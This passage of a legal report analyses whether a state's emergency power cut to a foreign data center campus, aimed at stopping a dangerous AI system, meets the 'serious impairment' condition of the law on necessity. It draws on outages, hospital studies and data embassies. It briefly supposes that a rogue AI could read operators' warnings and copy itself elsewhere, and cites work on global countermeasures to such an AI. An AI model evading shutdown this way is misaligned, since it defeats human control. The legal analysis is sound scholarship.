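The income from hosting data centers is unlikely to be an essential interest for a large economy. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for the British Parliament, cites an industry estimate that the country's data centers add £4.7 billion a year to the economy. That is less than 0.2% of national output. The briefing also describes a £10 billion campus in Northumberland that may create only about 400 permanent jobs on site.

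The UK Government gives a much larger figure, 6.9% of GDP, for what it calls the data economy, which covers more than running data centers. State H should therefore emphasize what its people and companies do with the servers rather than the rent and taxes from the buildings. A very small country that lived mainly from hosting might have a stronger claim that the income itself is essential, as a small island might for its fishery.

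### Private losses and public needs

The owner of the campus could lose millions in refunds and cancelled contracts, but Article 25(1)(b) protects the essential interests of states and of the international community, and does not mention companies. British government lawyers accepted Portugal's seizures in 1832 despite a treaty protecting British-owned property, so they evidently believed that a loss to a British subject would not always defeat the plea. Schaller adds that after Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, even the tanker's owner did not protest. These are weak precedents, because the lawyers in 1832 did not compare the two countries' interests and the tanker was already a wreck.

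Two of the awards against Argentina, Enron and Sempra (both 2007), support the owner more directly. The tribunals reasoned that investors were the ultimate beneficiaries of the investment treaty, and that excusing Argentina would seriously impair the investors' essential interests. That may be right for a treaty designed to protect investors, but State A owes its duty to respect sovereignty to State H, not to the owner of a data center. The owner's losses would matter more to any later claim for compensation.

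However, private losses can add up to a public one. Most people who rely on Hall 3 are private customers of private banks, but the Commentary counts the interests of a state's people as well as those of the state. A failed card reader in one shop affects only the shopkeeper and a few customers, but many people may be unable to buy food or fuel if 30% of the country's card payments fail.

The 1939 case about Greece's debt to a Belgian company suggests which harms threaten an essential interest. According to Schaller, both governments accepted that a state need not pay a debt if paying would jeopardize its economic existence or the normal operation of essential public services, or disturb public order. The failure of a service that most companies use could have such effects, but one company's losses rarely do.

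A large number of users does not by itself make a service essential. For example, a video service with 20 million viewers is still entertainment. The UK Government reports that 28% of British businesses, and 62% of large ones, rely on data center services, but some use them to pay wages and others to send advertisements.

A state's interest in a service can also be essential when only a few people use it, if they badly need it. Arimatsu and Schmitt say that vaccines arriving during a pandemic could be essential even if the port that handles them is not. Hall 3 might hold, among the files of online shops, a private clinic's only dosing records for 60 seriously ill children. Under Germany's harm-based approach, State H could claim an essential interest in those children's safety even if no law classed the clinic as critical.

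## When an outage seriously impairs the host state's interests

A plea of necessity can succeed despite some harm to State H's hospitals, benefit payments and banks. Under Article 25(1)(b), it fails only if the shutdown would "seriously impair" an essential interest. A ten-minute interruption to card payments would not meet that threshold, but permanently erasing the country's hospital records clearly would. There is little legal guidance on whether a 72-hour power cut, which falls between these cases, would meet it.

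### Impairment and damage

Damage is any loss the shutdown causes, such as a ruined server, a refund or an afternoon of lost work. Impairment depends on how well an essential interest, such as medical care, still functions. If a fire destroyed Hall 2 but a second site took over within a minute, State H would face a huge repair bill and its doctors would barely notice. Patients could die if State A locked doctors out of undamaged servers for three days, even though there might be nothing to repair.

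The International Court of Justice treated serious impairment and damage as separate questions in its judgment on the Danube dams. The Court rejected Hungary's plea for other reasons, so it saw no need to decide whether Hungary had seriously impaired an essential interest of Czechoslovakia. It added that this did not prejudge the damage Czechoslovakia claimed to have suffered. State H's losses could likewise fall short of serious impairment and still support a claim for compensation.

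State A has to justify its breach, partly because the state making the plea usually knows the relevant facts. That reason applies poorly to the impairment of State H's interests, because State H has the hospital logs and payment records. A court would probably expect State H to produce them and might doubt its claim of disaster if it withheld them.

### A few sentences from the arbitrators

The Commentary does not specify how serious the impairment must be. Paragraph 17 restates the condition and then discusses how the competing interests compare. Yet Arimatsu and Schmitt expect this condition to decide whether a plea succeeds, once the two sides agree on which interests are essential.

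Courts can usually avoid deciding whether an act seriously impaired another state's interests. A plea of necessity has to satisfy every condition, so a court can reject it once it finds that the state had another option. The International Court of Justice did so in a 2004 advisory opinion, which found that Israel had not shown that building its wall along the chosen route in occupied Palestinian territory was the only way to protect itself. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) also includes a 1991 award in which Burundi lost to a Libyan investment company on the same ground.

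Four tribunals that heard American investors' claims over Argentina's economic crisis addressed the question, each in no more than a few sentences. The CMS tribunal (2005) asked what interest the United States had in its investment treaty with Argentina. It thought protecting investors was important to both states, but found it difficult to say whether this interest was essential. It concluded that Argentina had not impaired any essential interest of the United States, so the plea would not have failed on this point.

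In the LG&E decision (2006), published by ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, the tribunal addressed the facts in a single sentence, writing that it could not say Argentina had seriously impaired any other state's "rights". This wording is loose, because Article 25 refers to essential interests and every breach of an obligation infringes a right.

In the Sempra award (2007), also from ICSID, the tribunal found serious impairment of the investor's essential interest, but it doubted that the United States would regard Argentina's plea as impairing its own essential interests. The Enron award adds little independent support because, according to Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, the two tribunals rejected necessity in several pages of nearly identical discussion.

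None of the four tribunals counted how many people had suffered or for how long. State A could still use the CMS award to argue that a breach is not automatically a serious impairment, because the tribunal found that Argentina had broken the treaty but had not impaired an essential interest of the United States. State H could answer that the United States had little at stake in that case. Argentina's gas tariffs cost some American companies money, whereas a data center outage could prevent hospitals from reading patients' records.

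Schaller doubts that customary law contains this condition. He found little state practice to support it, and in older disputes, such as the *Caroline* affair, neither government weighed the other's interests against its own. He also notes that in 1990 the arbitrators in the *Rainbow Warrior* dispute between New Zealand and France stressed that the Commission's draft article on necessity was controversial. If he is right, State A might not have to answer under this condition for the outage's effect on the hospitals. But he was writing in 2017, and several governments have since included the condition in their national positions.

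### How governments word the limit

The positions collected by CCDCOE contain four versions of the limit, two of them from the same government:

| Text | What the act must not do to the other state |
|---|---|
| Article 25 (2001) | "seriously impair an essential interest" |
| France (2019) | "seriously harm a vital interest" |
| Netherlands (2019), in its list of conditions | amount to "a serious interference with the essential interests" |
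| Netherlands (2019), in its closing summary | cause any "interference with the essential interests" |
| Czech Republic (2024) | "result in serious impairment" of an essential interest |

Apart from the word "vital", the French test is close to Article 25. France also says that its measures would remain "peaceful".

The Dutch word "interference" describes what the acting state does, whereas "impairment" describes the effect on the interest. Someone who took control of a hospital's network for an hour and changed nothing would have seriously interfered with it, but might not have affected patients' care. The Dutch summary is stricter still, because read literally it would defeat a plea over a one-second interruption to a bank. It is probably shorthand for the list of conditions, but if State A were the Netherlands, State H would still quote it.

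The Czech position turns on the harm expected when a state acts, since it allows an act that "would not result" in serious impairment. This matters if the harm turns out worse than anyone expected. Suppose State A had good evidence that the hospitals kept working copies of their records elsewhere, but the copies turned out to be corrupt. State A might keep its plea on the Czech wording, but would lose it if only the actual result counted.

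Arimatsu and Schmitt are stricter, because they would deny the plea whenever another state's essential interests are at risk of serious impairment. On their view, State A's plea might fail even if the outage turned out to cause no serious impairment. The Court judges a peril on the evidence available at the time, and it would be odd to judge the impairment purely by hindsight. A fair compromise would hold State A responsible for harm that it foresaw or could have discovered by making reasonable checks of what runs on the campus, so that it would not benefit from failing to check.

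The other states give less detail on this condition. Japan only refers to the requirements of Article 25. Germany, Sweden and Switzerland do not spell out the condition in their statements on necessity, although Germany accepts that the Articles reflect customary law on the plea. Norway would allow a state to set aside obligations "of lesser weight or urgency", a test that compares the obligations rather than measuring the harm.

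The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* is no more precise. Its Rule 26, on necessity, omits the condition, but Schaller notes that the commentary calls it a "key limitation". The manual does describe how grave the peril to State A must be. It must threaten to destroy an interest or make it "largely dysfunctional", and "mere inconvenience, irritation, or minor disruption" is not enough.

The lower end of that scale applies equally to State H, because if irritation cannot justify State A's plea, it should not defeat the plea either. The upper end may be too high a threshold for State H, because Article 25 requires a "grave" peril but only a "serious" impairment. A health service that could treat only 70% of its usual patients would not be largely dysfunctional, but most people would call it seriously impaired.

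### Six things to measure

The table below is a synthesis of the wording of Article 25, the governments' statements and the outages described afterwards. It has no official standing.

| Factor | What to measure | Suggests serious impairment | Suggests inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | Cases beyond the number expected without the outage | Deaths or lasting injuries traceable to it | Longer waits but no worse results |
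| People affected | Those who needed the service and went without | A large part of the population, or a small group in great need | Users who could easily wait |
| Duration | Time until people receive the service again | Longer than cash, stocks or paper procedures last | Over before most people need the service |
| Reversibility | What nobody can restore afterwards | Lost records or missed treatment | Late payments that arrive in full |
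| Failover | Share of the work that backups or manual methods carry | Backups fail, or carry only a small share | Backups carry nearly everything |
| Timing | What was due to happen during the outage | Payday, an epidemic or an election | A quiet weekend |

Three of these factors can be combined into a rough estimate of unmet need. If people make *d* requests an hour for a service, the outage lasts *t* hours, and backups or paper methods handle a share *f* of the requests, then:

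unmet requests = *d* × *t* × (1 − *f*)

Suppose clinics request 10,000 patient records an hour during a 72-hour outage. If local copies can fill 60% of the requests, 288,000 go unanswered, compared with 36,000 if they can fill 95%. The same power cut can therefore impair one country's interests far more than another's.

The formula is useful for comparing outages of the same service, but it can mislead when comparing outages of different services. A million people who wait an hour to renew a driving licence lose about as many hours as 14,000 people who go without medical care for three days, but nobody would regard these as equally serious. The formula also treats every hour alike, although a hospital may cope well for one shift and badly by the third day, when staff are tired and paper charts have piled up.

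Deaths and lasting injuries deserve the most weight, because nobody can repair them later. Indirect harm should count too. When judging the danger to an acting state, Arimatsu and Schmitt include foreseeable knock-on effects, such as those through a supply chain. The same rule should apply when judging harm to State H. If a pharmacist cannot check a dose because the prescription is stored in Hall 2, the outage has harmed the patient even though the pharmacy's own computers work.

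### Government services after the Daejeon fire

South Korea's government lost a large part of its computing on the evening of 26 September 2025, when a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data center that served ministries and agencies across the country. Firefighters took about 22 hours to put the fire out. Officials first counted 647 systems offline and later raised the total to 709.

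People could not use mobile identity cards, the post office's banking services or the main portal for official documents. Bereaved families had to call crematoriums one by one because the national booking system was down. The outage came about a week before the Chuseok holiday, while the post office was handling its seasonal rush of parcels.

Officials restored the most heavily used services first. Postal banking returned after about two days, and the main portal was working again on Monday 29 September. But two weeks after the fire, only about 30% of the 709 systems were running, and the government did not finish restoring those at Daejeon until mid-November.

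Some of the harm was permanent. The fire destroyed a shared drive holding 858 terabytes of civil servants' work files, and the government had no outside backup of it. Failover was also inadequate more generally. The government had been planning a backup center in Gongju for years, but it was not yet operating.

Under the six factors, the Daejeon fire seriously impaired the South Korean state's functioning, although the fire itself killed nobody. It affected services nationwide, hundreds of them for weeks, and permanently erased records. Impairment can be serious even if the government continues to function.

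The first three days alone are harder to classify. By the end of the third day, the services most people used were coming back. If everything else had returned at the same time and no files had been lost, the episode would have looked more like a severe inconvenience, except for anyone who had urgently needed a payment or a document. State A could use this to defend a 72-hour cut to Hall 2's tax system, but the argument would be less persuasive for benefit payments due that weekend, because a family with no savings cannot put off buying food.

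### Banks and card payments

Visa's outage in Europe on 1 June 2018 was a large but tolerable interruption. A switch in one of Visa's data centers partly failed, and the backup did not take over properly. Over about ten hours, 5.2 million of 51.2 million attempted transactions failed. Shoppers were stranded at tills and petrol stations, but many could try again, use cash or pay with another company's card. Visa fixed the fault that night.

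State A's shutdown would stop 30% of State H's card payments for 72 hours. Multiplying the share of failed payments by the hours gives 21.6 for the shutdown and about 1 for the Visa failure. The difference is probably larger, because the Visa figure covers only Visa payments, and one in ten of those is a smaller share of all card payments. Many people can also get through an evening without a card, but by the third day they may have run out of cash and food.

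The Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers in the Gulf on 1 March 2026 did more lasting damage. The law of armed conflict governs those strikes, so they are useful here only as evidence of how outages affect services. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes significant disruption to financial, business and consumer services in the United Arab Emirates and the wider region.

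Amazon groups its data centers into regions, each with several separate sites called availability zones. If one zone loses power, customers can switch to another nearby. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time and impaired one in Bahrain. Ordinary failover plans did not work because they assume that only one zone will fail.

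Three large banks, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, reported significant outages, as did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan. Careem, an app millions of residents use for taxis and food deliveries, also went down. The data centers had structural, fire and water damage, and Amazon warned that recovery would be slow. It told customers to restore their systems from remote backups and run them in other parts of the world.

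Some customers could not legally follow that advice because, as Christian explains, governments often require banks, hospitals and public agencies to keep their data inside the country. They had to wait for the damaged sites to be restored or break the rules. State A might argue that a host state with such a law has caused part of its own loss. The argument has some force if State H could have suspended the law for a few days and refused, but less if the hospitals had never copied their data abroad, because suspending the law on the day of the shutdown would not create a copy.

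The Gulf outages probably seriously impaired the Emirates' financial services. Several major banks had trouble at once, their normal backups failed, and the damage ruled out a quick restart. This judgment is provisional because neither Christian nor RUSI reports how many payments failed or how long each bank was offline. Careem's outage would not be serious on its own, although a delivery service can matter more when people are sheltering from drones.

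According to RUSI, most governments do not know in detail which of their critical services depend on which cloud data centers. State H might therefore struggle to prove how much the shutdown harmed it. State A would have even more trouble predicting the harm, which it would need to do before cutting the power.

### Hospitals without their computers

Researchers have measured the effects of hospital computer outages, mostly after cyberattacks. Some studies found no detectable deaths while others reported alarming results, partly because the outages varied widely in length.

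In May 2021 a ransomware attack disabled systems at Scripps Health, a hospital group in San Diego, for about four weeks. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied two nearby emergency departments that the attackers had not touched. They compared the four weeks before the attack with the attack period:

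| Measure at the two nearby departments | Before | During |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Median time in the waiting room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Patients who left without seeing a doctor | 158 | 360 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

A ten-minute longer wait is an inconvenience for most patients. The rise in strokes is more worrying. The attack presumably did not cause more strokes in San Diego, but ambulances were taking patients to other hospitals, and delay can leave a stroke patient unable to speak or use an arm.

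Some of the same researchers reported in 2024 on cardiac arrests at these neighbouring hospitals. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% before the attack to 4.5% during it, and recovered afterwards. The study covered only a few dozen such patients, so chance could explain part of the fall. It was also observational, so other changes that month may have contributed.

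These findings matter for State H because a hospital that loses its systems relies partly on its neighbours' staff and empty beds. San Diego's other hospitals could take some of the patients Scripps could not treat. If most of the hospitals in a region kept their records in Hall 2, an outage there might leave no hospital able to take diverted ambulances.

The WannaCry attack on England's National Health Service in May 2017 had milder effects. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared the week of the attack with ordinary weeks. Daily admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%, with planned admissions falling more than emergency ones. The study valued the lost activity at £5.9 million and found no difference in mortality.

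On those figures, WannaCry was a costly disruption that probably fell short of seriously impairing the country's health care as a whole. The infected hospitals kept treating most of their patients, and the wider health service could absorb much of the rest. The mortality result may still understate the harm, because a study of total deaths can miss a handful of people who died because of a delay, and it cannot detect someone whose cancer was found too late to cure.

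Short outages can be widespread and still do limited harm. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Tully and colleagues (2025) detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined. Most affected services came back within six hours. The researchers measured interruptions to computer services rather than injuries to patients, so the study does not establish that the outage was a serious impairment. It also does not rule one out at the hospitals that took days to recover.

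Establishing that an outage contributed to a death can take a long time. In June 2024 criminals launched a cyberattack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. A year later King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. If a court heard State H's complaint within weeks, the hospitals might have strong evidence of cancelled operations but no finished investigation of any death.

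State A could fairly argue that losing the records in Hall 2 may do less harm than an attack that also disables scanners, telephones and laboratory machines. State H would need to show how losing the records would limit what its doctors can do. A surgeon can postpone a knee replacement, but an emergency doctor may have to treat an unconscious patient without knowing about an allergy or a blood-thinning drug.

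### Why the outage can outlast the power cut

A remote power cut is less harmful than a missile strike. The buildings, servers and data survive, and State A can restore power early if the AI system is safe after 20 hours. Amazon's customers in the Gulf could not expect an early end to their outage while the sites needed repairs. State A could reasonably argue that these differences make the impairment less serious, because reversibility and duration are both important.

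But the services take longer to restore than the power. Engineers must restart the cooling and the network before most of the servers, then bring up storage, databases and login systems in the right order. If the cut interrupted a database while it was saving a record, they may have to check it for errors before doctors can use it. Old equipment that has run continuously for years sometimes fails to restart. Once the systems are running, hospital staff must type in three days of paper notes, and until they finish, the electronic records are incomplete and possibly dangerous to rely on.

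The CrowdStrike failure shows that disruption can last much longer than its cause. The company withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the affected computers by hand, and some organizations took days to recover.

Power cuts can also break equipment. In May 2017 an engineer disconnected a power supply at a British Airways data center, and the power came back uncontrolled and damaged the systems there. The airline cancelled hundreds of flights over three days, disrupting travel for about 75,000 people. State A's shutdown is assumed to cause no physical damage, but a government planning a real shutdown could not be sure of avoiding it. If the damage were foreseeable, State H could also argue more easily that the shutdown was a use of force.

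The Daejeon fire offers a partial comparison. The fire directly damaged only 96 of the 647 systems first counted as offline. Officials had switched off the other 551 as a precaution, and many stayed offline for weeks. Some depended on storage or network equipment in the burnt part of the building, so an undamaged campus should recover faster. Still, the delay shows that one missing component can keep a working server out of use.

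Under Article 25(1)(b), an outage should count as lasting until people can use the services again. A 72-hour power cut followed by 48 hours of repairs leaves patients' records unavailable for five days. State A might object that State H was responsible for the repairs, and a court could disregard delays that State H caused through neglect or exaggerated to strengthen its case. But ordinary restart time is a foreseeable result of cutting the power, so State A should have included it when estimating the harm.

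State A could shorten the outage by warning the operators early enough for them to save their data and shut down the servers in an orderly way. Even 30 minutes' notice might keep many databases from being corrupted and give hospitals time to print lists of patients' medicines. But if the AI system in Hall 1 can read the operators' messages, the warning would also give it 30 minutes to copy itself elsewhere.

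## Third states and shared services that depend on the same servers

State T has no part in the dispute, but it keeps a backup of its land registry in Hall 3, so the backup stops when State A cuts the power. Ordinarily, State T would only lack a spare copy for three days. But if a flood had just destroyed its main servers and it was running the registry from Hall 3, nobody in State T could complete a house sale during those three days, and banks could not check who owned the property they were lending against.

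Article 25(1)(b) protects the essential interests of "the State or States towards which the obligation exists" and of the international community as a whole. State A owes its duty to respect State H's sovereignty to State H, and one country's land registry is unlikely to be an essential interest of the whole international community. State T may therefore have no protection. But State A may owe State T a separate duty, or State T's loss may be one of the competing interests that the International Law Commission mentions in paragraph 17 of the Commentary.

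### If State T is unprotected

Read literally, Article 25(1)(b) lets State A ignore the registry when it pleads necessity against State H. The International Law Commission similarly accepted that countermeasures may incidentally affect other states, for example when suspending a trade agreement bankrupts companies. It said that third states with no individual rights in the matter "cannot complain".

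The comparison with countermeasures is imperfect because countermeasures put pressure on a state that has broken the law. State H may be as innocent as State T, so it seems arbitrary to protect only the state where the servers are located. On the literal reading, a shutdown could paralyse ten foreign governments and still satisfy this part of the test if State H's own services kept running. State H could then object only if the harm was serious enough to affect the international community itself.

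Although State T could not defeat the plea, it might still receive some compensation. Article 27 leaves open compensation for material loss, and the Commission refers there to loss suffered by "any State directly affected", which is broad enough to include State T. State T could therefore ask State A to cover the cost of the delayed sales.

### If State A owes State T a separate duty

State T would be in a much stronger position if State A had broken an obligation owed to State T individually. According to the Commission's commentary on Article 42, such an obligation can come from a treaty, a one-sided commitment or customary law. A promise by State A not to disrupt State T's public registers would create one.

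Without a promise, State T would have to argue that the shutdown violated its own sovereignty. Many Western governments accept that interfering with an inherently governmental function can violate sovereignty, and recording who owns land is such a function. State A's lack of intent to affect State T would not matter. State A could reply that it did not touch any equipment in State T, where the registry's office computers still work but have nothing to connect to. On the British view, State T would need to show coercion, and State A was not trying to make it do anything.

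Schaller warns that defensive cyber operations often have unintended effects on third states because networks are closely connected. He gives the example of a state that shuts down foreign infrastructure that a larger region depends on for communication. Even if the shutdown is lawful towards one state, it may breach an obligation to another, and the plea of necessity may then be the only defence available.

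If State H had broken the law by knowingly sheltering the attack, State A might be able to justify the shutdown against State H as a countermeasure. It would then need the plea of necessity only against State T, and the court would have to decide whether the loss of the land registry was a serious impairment. Three days without house sales probably would not qualify, though losing State T's treasury system for that long might.

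State A's plea of necessity could also succeed against one state and fail against the other. The plea excuses the breach of a particular obligation, so State A would have to satisfy Article 25(1)(b) separately for each state to which it owed an obligation.

### Data embassies

A data embassy holds a state's own records in another country, under an agreement that protects them from the host's authorities. Estonia agreed to open the first one in Luxembourg in 2017, ten years after cyberattacks knocked out its banks, newspapers and government websites. e-Estonia (2020), a publication about the country's digital services, lists the records Estonia would back up there, including those of the courts, the treasury, taxpayers, landowners and the population. The data embassy can also run the most critical services, according to e-Estonia, so an outage in Luxembourg could interrupt government in Estonia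 if the servers at home had already failed.

The full text of the agreement is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* No 7185 (2017), the bill for Luxembourg's parliament to approve it. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's approval, though they may presume it in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg must treat the data as Estonia's archives and protect the premises from intrusion and damage as well as it protects its own.

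These are all Luxembourg's duties. If Estonia were State T and Luxembourg State H, State A would owe Estonia nothing under the agreement itself. Austria's national position of April 2024, which the International cyber law: interactive toolkit reproduces in *Diplomatic and consular law*, is that such agreements bind only their parties.

State T might turn to diplomatic law, which protects an embassy's archives wherever they are. But the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* records a disagreement among its experts about whether every state must respect archives stored on private servers, or only the state that receives the diplomats. A data embassy is also not legally an embassy. Luxembourg's government told parliament that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the main treaty on the subject, did not apply to Estonia's data center. Even if State A had to treat the data as inviolable, it could say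 that it cut power to a campus without reading, copying or seizing anything.

The guest state has a better argument based on sovereignty. Austria has said that destroying a government's data in its data embassy "may be considered a violation of sovereignty" of both the guest and the host. On this view, State A would owe a duty directly to State T, so State T would fall within the words of Article 25(1)(b). But the statement is cautious and comes from a single government. It also concerns destroying data, whereas State A's power cut is supposed to leave the data intact.

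If Austria is right, it is because the data belongs to a government, so State T could make the same argument if it had rented ordinary server space in Hall 3. A published data embassy agreement would still help State T, because State A could not easily claim not to have known whose records were there.

Newer schemes will make these questions more common. Monaco opened its own data embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) describes a 2018 Bahraini law and a draft law that Saudi Arabia published in April 2025, both meant to attract other countries' data. India has explored an arrangement with the United Arab Emirates, where Iranian strikes disrupted data centers this March. No standard legal model exists, so each guest state's protection depends on its treaty with the host.

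Nighat calls a data embassy a bet that legal jurisdiction can substitute for physical control. The bet matters most to a government that has lost its territory. Suppose an invader has occupied State T, and State T's government in exile pays pensions and issues identity documents from Hall 3. A 72-hour power cut would stop most of the state's remaining functions. If State A owed State T no duty, State A's plea against State H could succeed without anyone considering the harm to State T. That result is hard to defend and is a good reason to extend Austria's view to cover long interruptions as well as the destruction of data.

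### If every competing interest counts

Paragraph 17 of the Commentary might help State T even if State A owes it no obligation. The International Law Commission refers there to "the other State or States concerned", which is looser than the wording of the Article. It also says that the interest State A relies on must outweigh "all other considerations" on a reasonable assessment of the competing interests, "whether these are individual or collective". State T is certainly a State concerned, and the loss of its registry is one of the considerations to be weighed.

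State A can reply, with good reason, that the Commission was explaining the condition in Article 25(1)(b), because it introduces this sentence with "in other words". That condition protects only the states owed the obligation and the international community, and "individual or collective" may simply refer to those two. The Commission's supporting footnote cites the 1997 judgment on the Danube dams, which does not show that an outsider's losses count, because the other state in that case was Hungary's treaty partner.

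This reading would give the fairest results, since a hospital patient in State T matters as much as one in State H. But it has the weakest basis in the text. State T would do better to prove a breach of its own sovereignty, and to rely on paragraph 17 only if that failed.

### When an outage harms the international community

An outage harms the international community only if the service meets a need that states and their peoples share, such as communication, trade or protection from disease, and if its loss is serious for the world as a whole.

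The core systems of the internet are the clearest candidate for an interest that states share. They include the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers computers use, and the routing system, which directs traffic between networks. In 2017 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and technical experts, proposed that nobody should intentionally and substantially damage this "public core". The proposal is not binding, but it supports treating these systems as a shared interest. The systems' operators keep copies in many countries, so cutting the power to one data center campus would rarely do worldwide harm.

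A government that feared an AI system had already spread everywhere might consider much broader measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, found that shutting down the global internet without preparation would cause massive economic harm and significant harm to human well-being. Financial systems, public safety and the control of critical infrastructure depend on the internet. Vermeer also expected that detonating nuclear warheads in space to create an electromagnetic pulse would cause massive collateral damage, especially to electricity supplies. Either measure would seriously impair the essential interests of the international community on any sensible definition, and the nuclear one would also raise the separate issue of the prohibition on the use of force.

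Cross-border payments fall in between. Swift, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries payment messages for more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. If it stopped everywhere for three days, importers might be unable to pay for food and fuel, and State H could reasonably call that a harm to the international community. A shorter or more regional failure would probably not qualify. In October 2020, for example, the system that settles large euro payments between banks was down for almost 11 hours, which affected banks in many countries. Hall 3's card payments are a national service, so losing them harms State H rather than the world.

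The harm from losing access to disease data depends on when the outage happens. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalized the genetic sequence for their coronavirus vaccine on 13 January 2020, days after scientists posted the virus's genome online. If the only site with the genome had been down for 72 hours, they might have started three days late. In an ordinary week, the same outage would only delay some research.

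About 35 states support the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs its supercomputers in Bologna. Disabling them as a cyclone approached could lead to deaths in countries with no connection to Italy or the AI system. Most countries would still have forecasts, though poorer ones, because other centers also run global forecasts. The harm would be more serious if the outage also stopped the exchange of observations that all these forecasts depend on.

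State H might also argue that disabling data embassies threatens a practice on which all governments rely. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1980, after Iran detained American diplomats. Iran owed its duties to the United States, but the Court warned the entire international community that such events could harm the law that protects diplomats. However, that law is centuries old, while few governments use data embassies so far.

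### How the number of dependent states changes the test

If State A owes each dependent state a separate duty, every additional state is another chance for the plea to fail. Suppose there are *n* such states, and each has the same independent probability *p* of suffering a serious impairment. The probability that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 5%, the result is 5% for one state, 40% for ten and 79% for 30. The figures for ten and 30 states are probably too high, because real outages are not independent: a quick restart helps everyone. They still show why State A should look for the customer with the most to lose, such as a government with no other working copy of its population register, rather than judge the harm by the typical customer. If the plea failed against that state, State A could still rely on it against the others, but it would have acted wrongfully towards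 that state and would owe it full reparation.

If State A owes these states no separate duty, their number matters only if their combined harm counts as harm to the international community, or if a court adds up every loss under paragraph 17. Nobody has said how many states must be affected to meet the first condition. It would plausibly be met if thirty governments could not pay benefits for three days, even if no single loss amounted to a global emergency.

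Schaller would like procedures for cyber emergencies similar to those in the treaty on high-seas oil spills that governments agreed after the *Torrey Canyon* disaster. Under that treaty, a state that intervenes must normally consult the other affected states, notify them of what it intends to do, and consider the damage its measures may cause. State A could not consult 30 governments in a few hours, but agreed points of contact would at least let it ask which of them had no backup.

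Governments that gather other states' records in one place make this problem harder. Nighat describes Bahrain and Saudi Arabia as offering neutral ground for other countries' data. An AI company that rented a hall on a campus holding such data would be harder to shut down lawfully, whether or not it had chosen the site for that reason. The states that store data there could reduce the difficulty by keeping a second working copy elsewhere, because a 72-hour outage would then do them little harm.

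## Whether the host state's interests are weighed or are a bar

Suppose State A cuts the power to Hall 1, which stops the AI system there and prevents a catastrophe that would have killed much of a continent's population. The power cut also leaves doctors in State H unable to read patient records, and several hundred hospital patients die. This is clearly a serious impairment of State H's health care. Lawyers disagree about whether that impairment alone defeats State A's plea of necessity, or whether a court should compare the deaths in State H with the deaths State A prevented.

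Read literally, Article 25(1)(b) bars the plea if State A's act seriously impaired any essential interest of State H, however much harm the act prevented. On the balancing reading, the plea can still succeed if a court finds that the interest State A protected outweighs the competing interests.

| Harm to State H | What State A protected | Literal reading | Balancing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not serious | Far more important | Plea can succeed | Plea can succeed |
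| Not serious | No more important | Plea can succeed | Plea fails |
| Serious | Far more important | Plea fails | Plea can succeed |
| Serious | No more important | Plea fails | Plea fails |

In practice, the readings lead to different results mainly when State A does serious harm to State H to prevent something far worse. A minor harm to State H would rarely matter as much as the essential interest that State A must always be protecting from a grave peril.

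### The argument for a bar

State H's lawyers would start from the text:

1. State A can plead necessity only if it meets every condition in Article 25.
2. One condition is that the shutdown does not seriously impair an essential interest of State H.
3. The number of people State A saved elsewhere has no bearing on how badly State H's health care suffered.
4. So if the impairment was serious, the plea fails.

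The 1997 judgment on the Danube dams supports the first two steps, because the Court required a state to meet all the conditions together and included this one in its list. The third step is open to some doubt, because State A could argue that "seriously" is relative, so the same harm can be serious compared with a small benefit but not with an enormous one. That reading strains the word, since a hospital that cannot treat stroke patients safely is seriously impaired whether the power cut saved ten people or ten million.

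State H could also point to Article 24, under which a plea of distress fails if the act is likely to create a "comparable or greater peril". Article 25, on necessity, contains no such comparison, and State H could argue that the International Law Commission would have included one if it had intended the interests to be weighed.

France, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic have also described the condition as a limit. Each lists the harm that an acting state must not cause, and none says that a large enough benefit would excuse it. These statements carry weight as evidence of customary law, but they are few and short, and none of the three governments was considering a case in which millions of lives were at stake.

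Manton finds the literal reading in *Von Pezold v Zimbabwe*, the 2015 award about occupied farms. The tribunal held that Zimbabwe had practised racial discrimination, which breached an obligation owed to all states. It concluded that this impaired an essential interest of the international community, and it did not weigh that interest against anything. Manton objects that the tribunal never explained why the impairment was serious. The award is therefore weak support for a bar, although few people would want a government to be able to justify racial discrimination by pointing to some other benefit.

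### The argument for weighing

State A's lawyers would rely more on the Commission's explanation of Article 25 than on its wording:

1. Article 25 is evidence of customary law and not a treaty, so a court should read it together with the Commentary.
2. In paragraph 17 of the Commentary, the Commission restates the condition as a requirement that the interest State A relies on outweigh all other considerations, on a reasonable assessment.
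3. The Commission's drafting records show that it intended such a comparison from the beginning.
4. So serious harm to State H defeats the plea only if State A's interest does not outweigh it.

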